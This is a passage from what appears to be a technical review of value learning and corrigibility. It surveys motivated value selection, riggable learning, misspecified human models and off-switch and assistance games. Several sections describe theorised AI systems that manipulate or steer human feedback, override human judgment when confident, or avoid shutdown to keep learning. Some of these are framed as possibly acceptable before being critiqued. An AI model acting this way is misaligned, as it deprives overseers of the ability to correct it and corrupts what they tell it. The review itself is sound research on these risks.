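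Active learning can make this problem worse by selecting the hardest cases. Asghari and colleagues expect comparing answers to become too difficult for people as AI systems improve. They suggest that an AI could explain why one answer is better, so a person only has to check the explanation. This makes the person's task easier but gives the AI more influence over the verdict.

### Steering the answers

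A system that learns its goal from people and also acts on it may benefit from hearing one answer instead of another. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) calls it motivated value selection when an agent's present values influence which values it learns. Such an agent might ask only certain people, wait until they are tired, phrase its questions misleadingly, or threaten someone.

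His example comes from a comedy sketch. An agent gives 50% each to two possible goals, baking cakes and killing people. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth 1 point if it serves the right goal. The agent can ask which goal is right, and it already knows the answer will be "cake". It chooses not to ask, because asking would lead it to bake a cake and score 1, while staying undecided would lead it to cause three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

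The fault is that the agent can predict the answer but doesn't use this knowledge until someone says it aloud. Armstrong proposes a rule called "conservation of expected ethics":

E[P(u is right) after action a] = P(u is right) now,

for every goal u and every action a. An agent that obeys this rule and expects to hear "cake" must already believe that cake is right. Three deaths are then worth nothing to it, and it gains nothing by staying silent.

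The rule must also hold given any particular fact. Suppose the agent will be able to make three of one thing but only one of the other, and doesn't yet know whether cake is the easier one. It expects to score 1.5. If someone tells it "the right goal is the harder one", it will score only 1, so it would rather not hear this. The overall probability of "cake" stays at 50%, which satisfies the simple form of the rule. But given that cake is easier, the news lowers the probability of "cake" from 50% to 0.

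A Bayesian learner with an accurate model of the human has some protection against steering. If a leading question would get the answer "yes" 95% of the time under every hypothesis, its expected information gain is zero, and a "yes" won't change the learner's beliefs. A reward model trained on the raw answers would be trained to count that "yes" as real approval. Laidlaw and colleagues make a related argument for their approach, in which the assistant's score depends on the person's hidden goal and not on the person's feedback, so deceiving the person doesn't earn any reward.

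### When an agent cannot rig what it learns

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two conditions for a safe learning process. It is unriggable if the average reward function that the agent expects to learn is the same whatever the agent does. It is uninfluenceable if

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h),

where h is everything the agent has done and observed, and the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The environment determines how probable each reward function R is, and the agent can only gather evidence about which environment it is in. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse is not always true.

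In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever goal that parent names. A child with the banker goal gets 10 points for succeeding, while a child with the doctor goal gets 1.

| What the child knows | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
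| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

If the parents agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. If their answers are independent, the child can't make "banker" more likely, but the choice of parent still affects which goal the child gets. If the child knows that the parents will disagree, asking is just a way of choosing the easier goal. The child would ask the mother even if doing so lost the child 1 point under both goals, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1.

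An agent can still manipulate a learning process that is unriggable. Suppose an agent's goal is to win a chess game, and a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, the agent can reverse its goal, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The chance that its goal will be a victory for white is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent reverses its goal anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

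Armstrong and colleagues tested the parent example in a small grid world, where each step cost 0.1 points. When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided them and went straight for the banker's money. This was worth 4.9 points by the standard the agent used while undecided, but its true reward was −0.1. Going to the doctor's stethoscope instead would have earned a true reward of 0.9.

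Their remedy is to define the right goal as what the agent would have learned by following a fixed default policy, such as going straight to the mother. The agent can still talk to the father or try to influence the mother, but neither changes what she would have said under the default policy. In the test, the modified agent went directly to the stethoscope because it already knew her answer.

Designers must choose this default policy in advance and define exactly what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Designers who want to prevent steering may therefore have to limit their own ability to correct the process later.

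## What happens when none of the hypotheses is right?

Good questions and honest answers help a learner only if one of its hypotheses is right, or nearly right. A learner that uses Bayes' theorem compares its hypotheses with one another, and it can't reject all of them because their probabilities always add up to 1. If every hypothesis is wrong, more evidence makes the learner confident of whichever one predicts the evidence best.

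### Growing certain of the nearest wrong hypothesis

Suppose a canteen serves two dishes, and 65% of diners pick the soup. A learner considers two explanations. If diners like the soup slightly better, it expects 60% to pick it, and if they like it much better, 80%. In fact the diners have no preference, and most take the soup because it is nearer the door.

The learner starts with even odds. Each diner who picks the soup multiplies the odds in favour of "slightly better" by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and each diner who picks the other dish multiplies them by 0.4/0.2 = 2. After 100 typical diners, the odds are

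0.75⁶⁵ × 2³⁵ ≈ 260 to 1.

The learner is now 99.6% sure that diners slightly prefer the soup. After another 100 diners, the odds are about 68,000 to 1.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true frequencies and a hypothesis's predictions determines how fast this happens. It is 0.005 nats for the 60% prediction and 0.061 nats for the 80% prediction (a nat is about 1.44 bits). "Slightly better" therefore gains about 0.056 nats per diner on average, so after 100 diners the odds are about e^(0.056 × 100), roughly the same as before. With enough independent observations, nearly all the probability goes to the hypothesis with the smallest divergence, even if that hypothesis is wrong.

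The divergence measures only how close a hypothesis's predictions are, so a hypothesis can have a low divergence and still be far from what people want. The carer who served fish could easily have imagined that the old man disliked it, which was true, but under her human model every plate he cleaned made that hypothesis less probable.

Three faults can cause this kind of trouble. The true reward may be missing from the set, as when the robot in the study has no hypothesis that the papers are keepsakes. The model of the human may be wrong, as the carer's was. Or the evidence may fit a right and a wrong hypothesis equally well, so the choice between them depends on the prior. More evidence of the same kind doesn't correct any of these faults.

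### When the human model is wrong

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe how a learner that infers rewards from behaviour can be wrong about which actions people could have taken, what they knew, or what they were planning. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes people know everything relevant will conclude that the person wanted a walk. It may also conclude that someone who keeps forgetting a password enjoys resetting it.

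The main example is a woman who has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last one. The tedium of writing counts as a loss of 1 point, and the learner has to estimate how much she values finishing. A perfectly rational person would write the paper on the first day or never, since waiting only delays it. But many people discount hyperbolically, giving extra weight to whatever happens immediately, so every day it seems better to start tomorrow.

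Steinhardt and Evans compared two learners on this problem. One modeled the woman as rational apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it was very confident that finishing the paper was worth less to her than the tedium of writing it. When she wrote the paper on the ninth day, it treated everything she had done as extremely noisy, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. The other learner also allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never became confident that she didn't care about finishing.

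The right explanation may not predict behaviour best. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. The hypothesis that this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A hypothesis that includes the plan could predict every day, but with a few small errors about how the plan works, it would do worse than the one that is completely wrong about the goal. The difference matters once a shortcut to the goal appears, because the first hypothesis predicts that the person will ignore it and carry on with the boring task.

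### Mistaking means for ends

The method that Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017 scores a clip by adding up the rewards in it. People often judge a clip by what they expect to happen afterwards, too. A chess player may prefer a clip in which she captures the queen, although all she wants is to win. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, therefore add a term for the expected future:

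score = r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_(T−1)) + V(s_T).

Here r is the reward in each situation of the clip, and V is the further reward the person expects after the clip ends. r represents only the person's goal, while V also depends on their beliefs, which may be false. Marklund and Van Roy prove that if r and V together fit all the person's preferences between clips, then r is correct. The proof relies on certain assumptions about how preferences between clips relate to preferences about the whole future.

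They tested this with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could leave through one edge and reappear at the opposite one, so the two chose differently between the same clips. From either person's choices, the learner recovered the shared goal to within 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, after about 15,000 comparisons. Learning was slower when V had a larger effect on the choices, and faster when both clips ended on the same square, because V then cancels out. The simulated people followed the formula exactly, which real people would not.

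A learner that omits V can converge on the wrong function. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that if such a learner receives unlimited comparisons between single steps from the same starting point, the reward it learns equals V plus a constant. The learner has learned how promising each situation looks and treats that as the goal.

Even a small mixture of the two can be disastrous. Their example has three states. From an ordinary state, the agent can try to reach a stepping stone, but it rarely succeeds. The stepping stone costs 1 point per step and leads to a valuable goal, after which the agent is back in the ordinary state. It can also stay on the stepping stone for as long as it likes. These are the numbers if the goal is worth 20 points and each attempt to leave the ordinary state has a 1% chance of success:

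| State | True reward | Value, relative to the ordinary state | 90% reward, 10% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepping stone | −1 | 18.6 | 0.96 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.8 | 19.98 |

A full round takes about 102 steps and earns 19 points, or 0.19 per step. The same round earns 0.21 per step under the mixed score in the last column, while standing on the stepping stone earns 0.96. An agent that maximises the mixed score will therefore stay on the stepping stone forever and lose 1 true point per step, the worst possible result.

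Marklund and colleagues point to a similar case in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. An agent trained on a learned reward had to cross a ladder to get a key. The agent received a high learned reward for being on the ladder, and it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. An ensemble may not reveal this kind of mistake, because all its members fit the same formula to the same choices.

### What evaluators believe they saw

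People may also be wrong about what a system has already done, like the evaluators who approved of the robotic hand because it appeared to be grasping the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating such approval as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened.

They describe behaviour by a list of features, such as "the hand grasps the ball". Each feature has an actual strength and a strength that the evaluator believes it has:

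true value = Σ actual strength × worth of the feature

feedback = Σ believed strength × worth of the feature.

For example, suppose a hand only hovers in front of a ball, but an evaluator believes with strength 0.9 that it grasped the ball and gives the clip 9 points. Grasping must then be worth 10 points, and the hovering earned none of them. A learner that ignores the evaluator's beliefs would give the hovering 9 points.

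This calculation has a unique answer only if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough. If she always believes that a ball was lifted exactly as much as it was grasped, her feedback shows only what the two are worth together. This matters only if the robot can actually grasp the ball without lifting it, because the feedback doesn't determine what grasping alone is worth. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if combinations of the believed features cover every combination that can actually occur.

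In practice, nobody has a list of the features that evaluators think in terms of. Lang and Forré show that a different list works if a linear formula can translate it into the evaluator's own features in a way that matches her beliefs. They suggest taking this list from the internal representations of a large language model, but the proposal is preliminary and the paper is theoretical. A wrong model of the evaluator's beliefs would also cause new errors. Her beliefs about a clip are sometimes easy to check, though, because researchers can ask whether she thinks the hand touched the ball.

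### How much error a human model can tolerate

No model of human behavior will be exactly right, so it matters which mistakes are harmless. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) answered this for the three most common models, assuming unlimited data. They used two standards, one requiring the learned reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the other requiring it to rank all policies in the same order.

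| What the learner assumes about people | Errors allowed if only the best policies must match | Errors allowed if the whole ranking must match |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if people take the best actions most often | Only a wrong β |
| Perfect choices | None | None, and even correct data leave the ranking open |
| Maximal causal entropy (reward plus a bonus for acting randomly) | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on the bonus |

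Boltzmann rationality is therefore the most forgiving of the three. But it still requires that people take the best action most often, and many human failings break that condition. The woman with the paper took the worse action on eight days out of nine, and the old man cleared his plate every time.

The learner must also know how the person's environment works and how heavily the person discounts later rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that a mistake about either one removes the guarantee for nearly any natural human model. They found the discounting result surprising because researchers usually choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily. However, the theorem requires the best policies to match exactly, so a nearly correct discount rate may still produce a nearly correct reward.

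In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure errors in the learned reward using a distance that is zero when two reward functions rank all policies identically. They conclude that very mild errors in the model of the human can lead to very large errors in the learned reward.

The Boltzmann formula illustrates how this can happen. With β = 1, the inferred difference in value between two actions is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If someone chooses a terrible action one time in a million, the learner infers that it is 13.8 points worse than the alternative. If the person also selects it by misclicking one time in a thousand, the learner infers a difference of only 6.9 points. The misclicks change how often the person chooses the action by less than 0.1 percentage points, but they halve the inferred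 difference in value.

### When the evidence fits several hypotheses equally well

Even with a correct model of human behaviour, many reward functions usually fit what a person does. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls this partial identifiability and describes exactly which reward functions remain possible under each common model.

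Some of the ambiguity is harmless. With no discounting, for example, adding 5 points to the reward whenever an agent enters a room and subtracting 5 whenever it leaves doesn't change which policies are best. More generally, if Φ is any function that assigns a number to each situation and γ is the discount factor, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ doesn't change how policies rank.

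Other differences are harmless only while the environment stays the same. If a machine dispenses tea or coffee with equal probability, someone who values tea at 10 and coffee at 0 will use it exactly as often as someone who values both at 5. When a new machine lets people choose, the first person will choose tea and the second won't mind which they get, but their old behaviour doesn't show which person is which. For this reason, none of the standard models can guarantee that the best policies under a learned reward are also best under the person's true reward once the environment works differently. Watching people in several environments can reduce this ambiguity.

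Uncertainty about people's rationality causes a more serious ambiguity. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment were certain to cure him. He may value smoking, or he may be addicted and in denial about the harm. Both theories predict that he will smoke in many circumstances. An assistant that assumed he values smoking might offer him cigarettes.

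Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a theorem about this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A learner sees only the behaviour p(R) and has to infer both R and p.

Consider a CoinRun player who always goes to the coin:

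| Planner | Reward for going to the coin | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | Goes to the coin |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | Goes to the coin |
| Indifferent: goes to the coin whatever the reward | 0 | Goes to the coin |

All three pairs predict the player's behaviour perfectly on every level, so observing more play never changes the odds the prior set between them. The indifferent planner would fit any reward function, so observation alone can't rule any out. A learner that gives equal probability to a reward function and its negative calculates an average reward of zero for every action, so it has no reason to choose one over another.

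Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the evidence, doesn't help identify the true pair of planner and reward. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program for the true pair can also compute the person's behaviour by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines turn that behaviour into one of the degenerate pairs, such as one whose reward gives 1 point for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. These pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the true one. Negating both the planner and the reward adds only two minus signs, so the resulting pair is about as simple as the true one.

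Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is probably much more complex than the degenerate ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would be actively misleading. The true pair has to specify, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number affects the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The results also depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which simple operations such as changing a sign take little code.

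People can judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as reasonable, and that they didn't learn these assumptions from observing behaviour alone. A learner would need similar assumptions too.

### How much an approximate reward has to get right

An approximate reward may still be good enough, depending on how powerful the system pursuing it is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a highly capable agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy. The proxy scores only outcomes, not how the agent achieves them.

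They start from two ways of acting in ignorance. A robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function might rearrange the world into something nobody would want to live in. The paper calls a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between these two levels. To stay above the threshold V on average, the proxy has to contain at least this much information about the true reward:

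information ≥ (1/p) × D(V, u).

The number p is the greatest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The number u is slightly above the average true value of the world that results from maximising a random reward. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and u. The factor 1/p appears because any one good outcome that designers identify will probably be unattainable, so they need to identify about 1/p of them.

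With V = 0.5, u = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the proxy needs about 2.3 million bits, which requires at least 2.3 million answers to yes-or-no questions. Collecting them would be expensive but possible. The paper's own estimate is far higher because it is based on the assumptions that describing one acceptable future could take terabytes and that designers might need to list millions or billions of them.

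These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share one value, but still treats the groups as unrelated. Real preferences have more structure. Someone who objects to one blackout will object to most others, so a single answer can rule out many outcomes. The theorem proves that approximate rewards are dangerous under its assumptions, but doesn't show how closely those assumptions match the real world.

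The result also applies to an agent with several hypotheses if it averages them and has stopped learning, because it is then maximising one fixed reward. Designers can avoid the danger by limiting how hard the agent optimises. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, even a tiny amount of information about the true reward can make a weakly optimising agent better than one with no such information. This fits the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, where the true score rose before it fell. The paper also suggests reducing the risk by having agents keep updating their reward while they act, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

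### Which remedies help

The simplest remedy is to widen the set of hypotheses. In the example of the woman with the paper, the learner that also considered hyperbolic discounting avoided a confident mistake. The formula with V also widens the set, because it includes the older formula as the case where V is zero. A learner that uses it will therefore still find the right reward if people ignore the future, but it has more to learn and may need more comparisons. In an experiment by Chan and colleagues that Skalse and Abate cite, wrong models of human behavior led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

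If designers widen the set of hypotheses to include every possible planner, even anti-rational and indifferent ones, behaviour is no longer evidence for one reward function over another. They therefore have to add the mistakes people actually make, such as procrastination and false beliefs, and exclude planners that no sensible observer would consider.

Designers can train the human model on data instead of writing it themselves. Laidlaw and colleagues did this for their Minecraft assistant, but they knew which house each player was trying to build. When nobody knows the goal, the learner has to infer both the reward and the planner from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this problem can't be solved without further assumptions. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried learning the two in separate steps and ran into serious practical difficulties.

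Combining several kinds of feedback helps if they go wrong in different ways. The woman's delays suggest that she doesn't care about her paper, but she would probably say that she does. A learner that models both has a reason to doubt that she is acting rationally. Similarly, comparing clips that end in the same place removes the effect of what people expect to happen next. But if every kind of feedback comes from evaluators who wrongly think the hand has grasped the ball, all of it will contain the same mistake.

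Designers can also test how well the best hypothesis fits the evidence. For 100 diners, the hypothesis that they slightly prefer the soup predicts 60 choices of soup, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the actual 65 would not look suspicious. For 10,000 diners, it predicts 6,000 with a standard deviation of 49, and the actual 6,500 is ten standard deviations too high. The test then clearly shows that the hypothesis is wrong, even though its posterior probability is close to 1. Assuming more noise can hide a bad fit, as happened when the woman finally wrote her paper, so a sudden rise in the estimated noise is also a warning.

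These tests need to focus on the predictions that matter. In the boring task example, the wrong theory fails on only one day in a hundred, so averaging over all the days would hardly reveal the failure. Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the person's goals and checking those with particular care. Even then, the theory that Bob values smoking could pass every test, because it predicts his behavior just as well as the theory that he is addicted does.

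## Does an uncertain system stay open to correction as it learns?

A learner that has become certain of a wrong hypothesis may still do little harm if people can stop it in time. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people switch it off or change it. Most goals give a capable system a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve them once it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues hoped that uncertainty about what people want would remove this reason, because the system could treat an attempt to switch it off as useful information.

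### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this hope into a formal model, now usually called an assistance game. A human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a prior over possible reward functions and learns from what the human does. If she wants coffee every morning, the robot should bring her some, not want coffee itself. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant plays a large game of this kind.

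The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In one example, she can make two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to her and a staple 0.49. If she were alone, she would make two paperclips. If she does that here, a robot that assumes she acts as if alone, and that started with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely, would estimate that a paperclip is worth 0.75. It would make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to her, instead of 50 of each, worth 50. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, which adds 4.1.

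Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play such a game perfectly by considering only the current situation and its beliefs about the reward. Whether it accepts correction therefore depends partly on those beliefs.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem of correction to one decision. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the human, U. It has three options:

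- act at once and bypass the human, which is worth U
- propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off
- switch itself off, which is worth 0

If the human always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options. She stops the robot only when the action would have harmed her, and the robot's aim is to serve her. Compared with the better of the other two options, waiting gains

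min{P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]}.

The robot gains by asking first whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) repeats an example of Russell's in which an assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. The booking is equally likely to have any value from −40 to 60, so making it at once is worth 10 on average. Asking is worth 18, because there is a 60% chance that Alice will agree, and the booking is then worth 30 on average.

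The argument holds only if Alice's answer depends on what the booking is worth to her. If the switch went off at random, the robot would have no reason to preserve it.

### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the human judges it wrongly with probability e. Acting at once is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1).

If the robot defers, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

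10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e).

The robot therefore prefers deferring to acting only while p is below 1 − e. With e = 0.2, these are the values:

| Probability that the action is good | Act | Defer | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −8 | −1 | Switch itself off |
| 60% | 2 | 4 | Defer |
| 80% | 6 | 6 | Act or defer |
| 90% | 8 | 7 | Act |

When the robot is 60% confident that an action is good, it is more likely to be wrong than the human is. At 90%, it is less likely to be wrong, so it overrides her. Even after hearing her refuse, it would still assign a 69% probability to the action being good.

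Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a different model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², waiting gains

σ² × (sensitivity of her choice to U) − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot's best guess).

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. When she is unreliable and the robot is confident, the second term is larger, so the robot won't defer to her. Sometimes that is the right outcome, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

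The stakes can make the robot much less tolerant of human error. In another of Neth's examples, the hotel's value is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so the assistant is 90% sure that Alice would like it. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking an infallible Alice is worth 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant books without asking if the error rate is above about 1.2%. A robot with the same confidence tolerated an error rate of 10% in the earlier example. The limit is lower here because a bad booking loses at most 10, while wrongly rejecting a good one loses 45 on average.

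Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. If the assistant could hear Alice's answer and still choose freely, listening would never make it worse off on average. But with ε = 2%, it would book the hotel whatever she answered, so it could listen every time and still never defer to her.

A designer can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that is too uncertain defers more but produces less value, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

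### Fully updated deference

As a system learns, its confidence may pass the threshold for acting alone. If the robot starts out 60% confident that an action is right and the human approves it, its confidence rises to 86%. If it later faces the same decision, it will act without asking, because its 14% chance of being wrong is now lower than the human's 20% chance.

A more knowledgeable system may stop deferring even to someone who never makes a mistake. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

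| Computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average utility of 1. The pair averages 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that observes everything the human observes never needs to defer to her. Giving the human more information can also make the assistant defer less, because the pair may then be able to coordinate in new ways.

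Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a more general objection, the problem of fully updated deference. In the off-switch game, the robot learns only from the human's decision. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* considers a system that can also learn by watching people. The system starts with three possible utility functions and begins to pursue the first. When its programmers move towards the off switch, it concludes that the second or third must be right.

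Suppose the system could score 100 points on either of these two functions by pursuing it alone, but would then score nothing on the other. A compromise would score 50 on both. If the system shut down, people would pursue what they really want and score 60, so shutting down is better than guessing or compromising. But the system could also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which function is right, and then score 100.

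Once an uncertain system has learned all it can about what people want, it has no further reason to defer to them. A system that can foresee this may resist being switched off while it is still unsure, because it expects to do better later.

Making people's values impossible to learn wouldn't keep the system open to correction. The system defers because it thinks people's choices reflect the right utility function, and if they do, it can learn from them. If it could learn nothing more from any observation, it would maximise average utility across its hypotheses. michaelcohen adds that the information an agent expects to gain from its own actions falls to zero fairly quickly, so its caution may not last long.

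### Is losing deference harmful?

The loss of deference may be harmless if the system has learned correctly. In the example with e = 0.2, a robot that is rightly 90% sure earns 8 points by acting and 7 by deferring, so people do better on average when it overrides them. Likewise, if the fully informed system really can achieve 100 points by people's standards, they would be wrong to switch it off. A commenter on michaelcohen's post describes such a system as "aligned but not corrigible".

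On this view, the problem in Yudkowsky's example comes from the prior. The system ends up with a bad goal only if the right one was missing from its hypotheses, or if it misread the evidence. Russell made a similar argument in an exchange with Yudkowsky, published in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). In one example there, a system wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, so it asks them which colour they like and then ignores everything else they want. Russell objected that a system could become certain of this goal only if its prior gave every other goal a probability of zero.

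Russell also questioned whether avoiding shutdown to keep observing has no downside. If observing might do harm, for example by using scarce resources, a system that wasn't sure people would allow this should ask about it too. Yudkowsky answered that a system stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. It can also foresee that moment and protect itself in advance.

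The claim that correct learning makes it harmless for a system to stop accepting correction assumes the hardest part, which is that the system will learn correctly. People wanted an off switch in case the learning procedure was wrong. If the switch is reliable only when the system will eventually learn the right values, designers still need a procedure that gives the right answer after all the evidence is in. Uncertainty may help while that point is far away, and researchers could use the time to improve their models of people, but they would still need such a procedure.

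Russell argued that a small error would be tolerable. If the system pursued a utility function that was "0.1% different", people would still get at least 99.9% of the available value, probably far more than they could achieve alone. But he measured the difference by the value people end up with, so the 99.9% figure is true by definition. The reward function that left out lava was right about all the familiar terrain but could still be disastrous.

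Another defence is that a Bayesian system can keep revising its beliefs. Suppose a robot is 99.9% sure that an action is good, and people judge wrongly 20% of the time. Each independent objection divides the odds that the action is good by four, so five would bring the probability just below 50%. This works only if people can object before the robot acts, and if it treats their objections as evidence. Gleave imagines an AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When the person asks for chocolate, it concludes that they are too embarrassed to admit their plain tastes. A hypothesis with a prior of zero also stays at zero however many people object.

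### How wrong assumptions remove deference

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed games in which a programming error makes a system ignore people from the start. A robot chooses between a safe option, worth 1, and a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the robot calculate 2 + 52θ instead. The risky option then seems to be worth 2 or 54, so the robot chooses it whatever it believes about θ and whatever the human orders.

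This error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of games, which subtracts 2.5 points from the human's average score per game. No other outcome is worth more than 2 points, so her average score is negative however well she plays. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it.

Carey then tried several repairs:

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| The robot must obey a shutdown order | The human can earn 0.9 on average, unless the robot can avoid the place where the switch works |
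| The robot gets a large reward for shutting down | It shuts down even when it is working properly |
| Shutting down earns the robot whatever it would have expected from continuing | It accepts shutdown if avoiding the switch costs it slightly, but not if avoiding it earns slightly more |

The earlier theorems don't cover these cases because they assume that the robot's posterior is correct. Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same failures as a sign error. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being good, but the designers set the prior at 90%. If people judge wrongly 20% of the time, the robot overrides them before it has learned anything, and earns 2 points on average instead of the 4 it would earn by deferring. The robot also stops deferring if the prior is right but the designers assume that people are wrong half the time.

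A system can be impossible to correct even while it is unsure what a person wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. The robot has two hypotheses about the shape the person wants, A and B. After the first two blocks, someone building A has to put the next one at the side, while someone building B can put it at the side or on top. The robot assumes the person acts as if building alone, so a block at the side is twice as probable under A as under B.

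Suppose she wants A, but the robot initially gives it a probability of only 25%. A block at the side raises this to 40%, so the robot still completes B. It also completes B after a block on top. If the robot initially gives the wrong shape a probability of more than two-thirds, she can't stop it from completing that shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac correct this by having the robot treat her move as deliberate teaching. Someone who wanted B could have made that clear with a block on top, so a block at the side must mean A. They prove that, in games where people can signal each goal with a distinct action, this works whatever the robot believed at first. But if someone who wanted B put the block at the side without meaning anything by it, the robot would build the wrong shape.

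### More rounds, harder questions and costly answers

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) changes three assumptions of the off-switch game. In the first test, the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions. It proposes one, and the human tells it to switch off. The robot learns that this action is bad, but the other might still be good, so it stays on and proposes that one next. Letting the human answer "wait" when she wants the robot to try something else solves this problem, because an order to switch off then means that nothing the robot could do is worthwhile.

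A robot that allows for human error will ignore more objections to long plans than to single actions, because people find long plans harder to judge. It could ask about one small step at a time, but people may not understand the consequences of a small step either. One commenter gives the example of a person approving individual bits that an AI sends over the internet.

Asking about every step also takes people's time. If each question costs c points in the example with values of +10 and −10, the robot defers rather than acts only while

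p < 1 − e − c/10.

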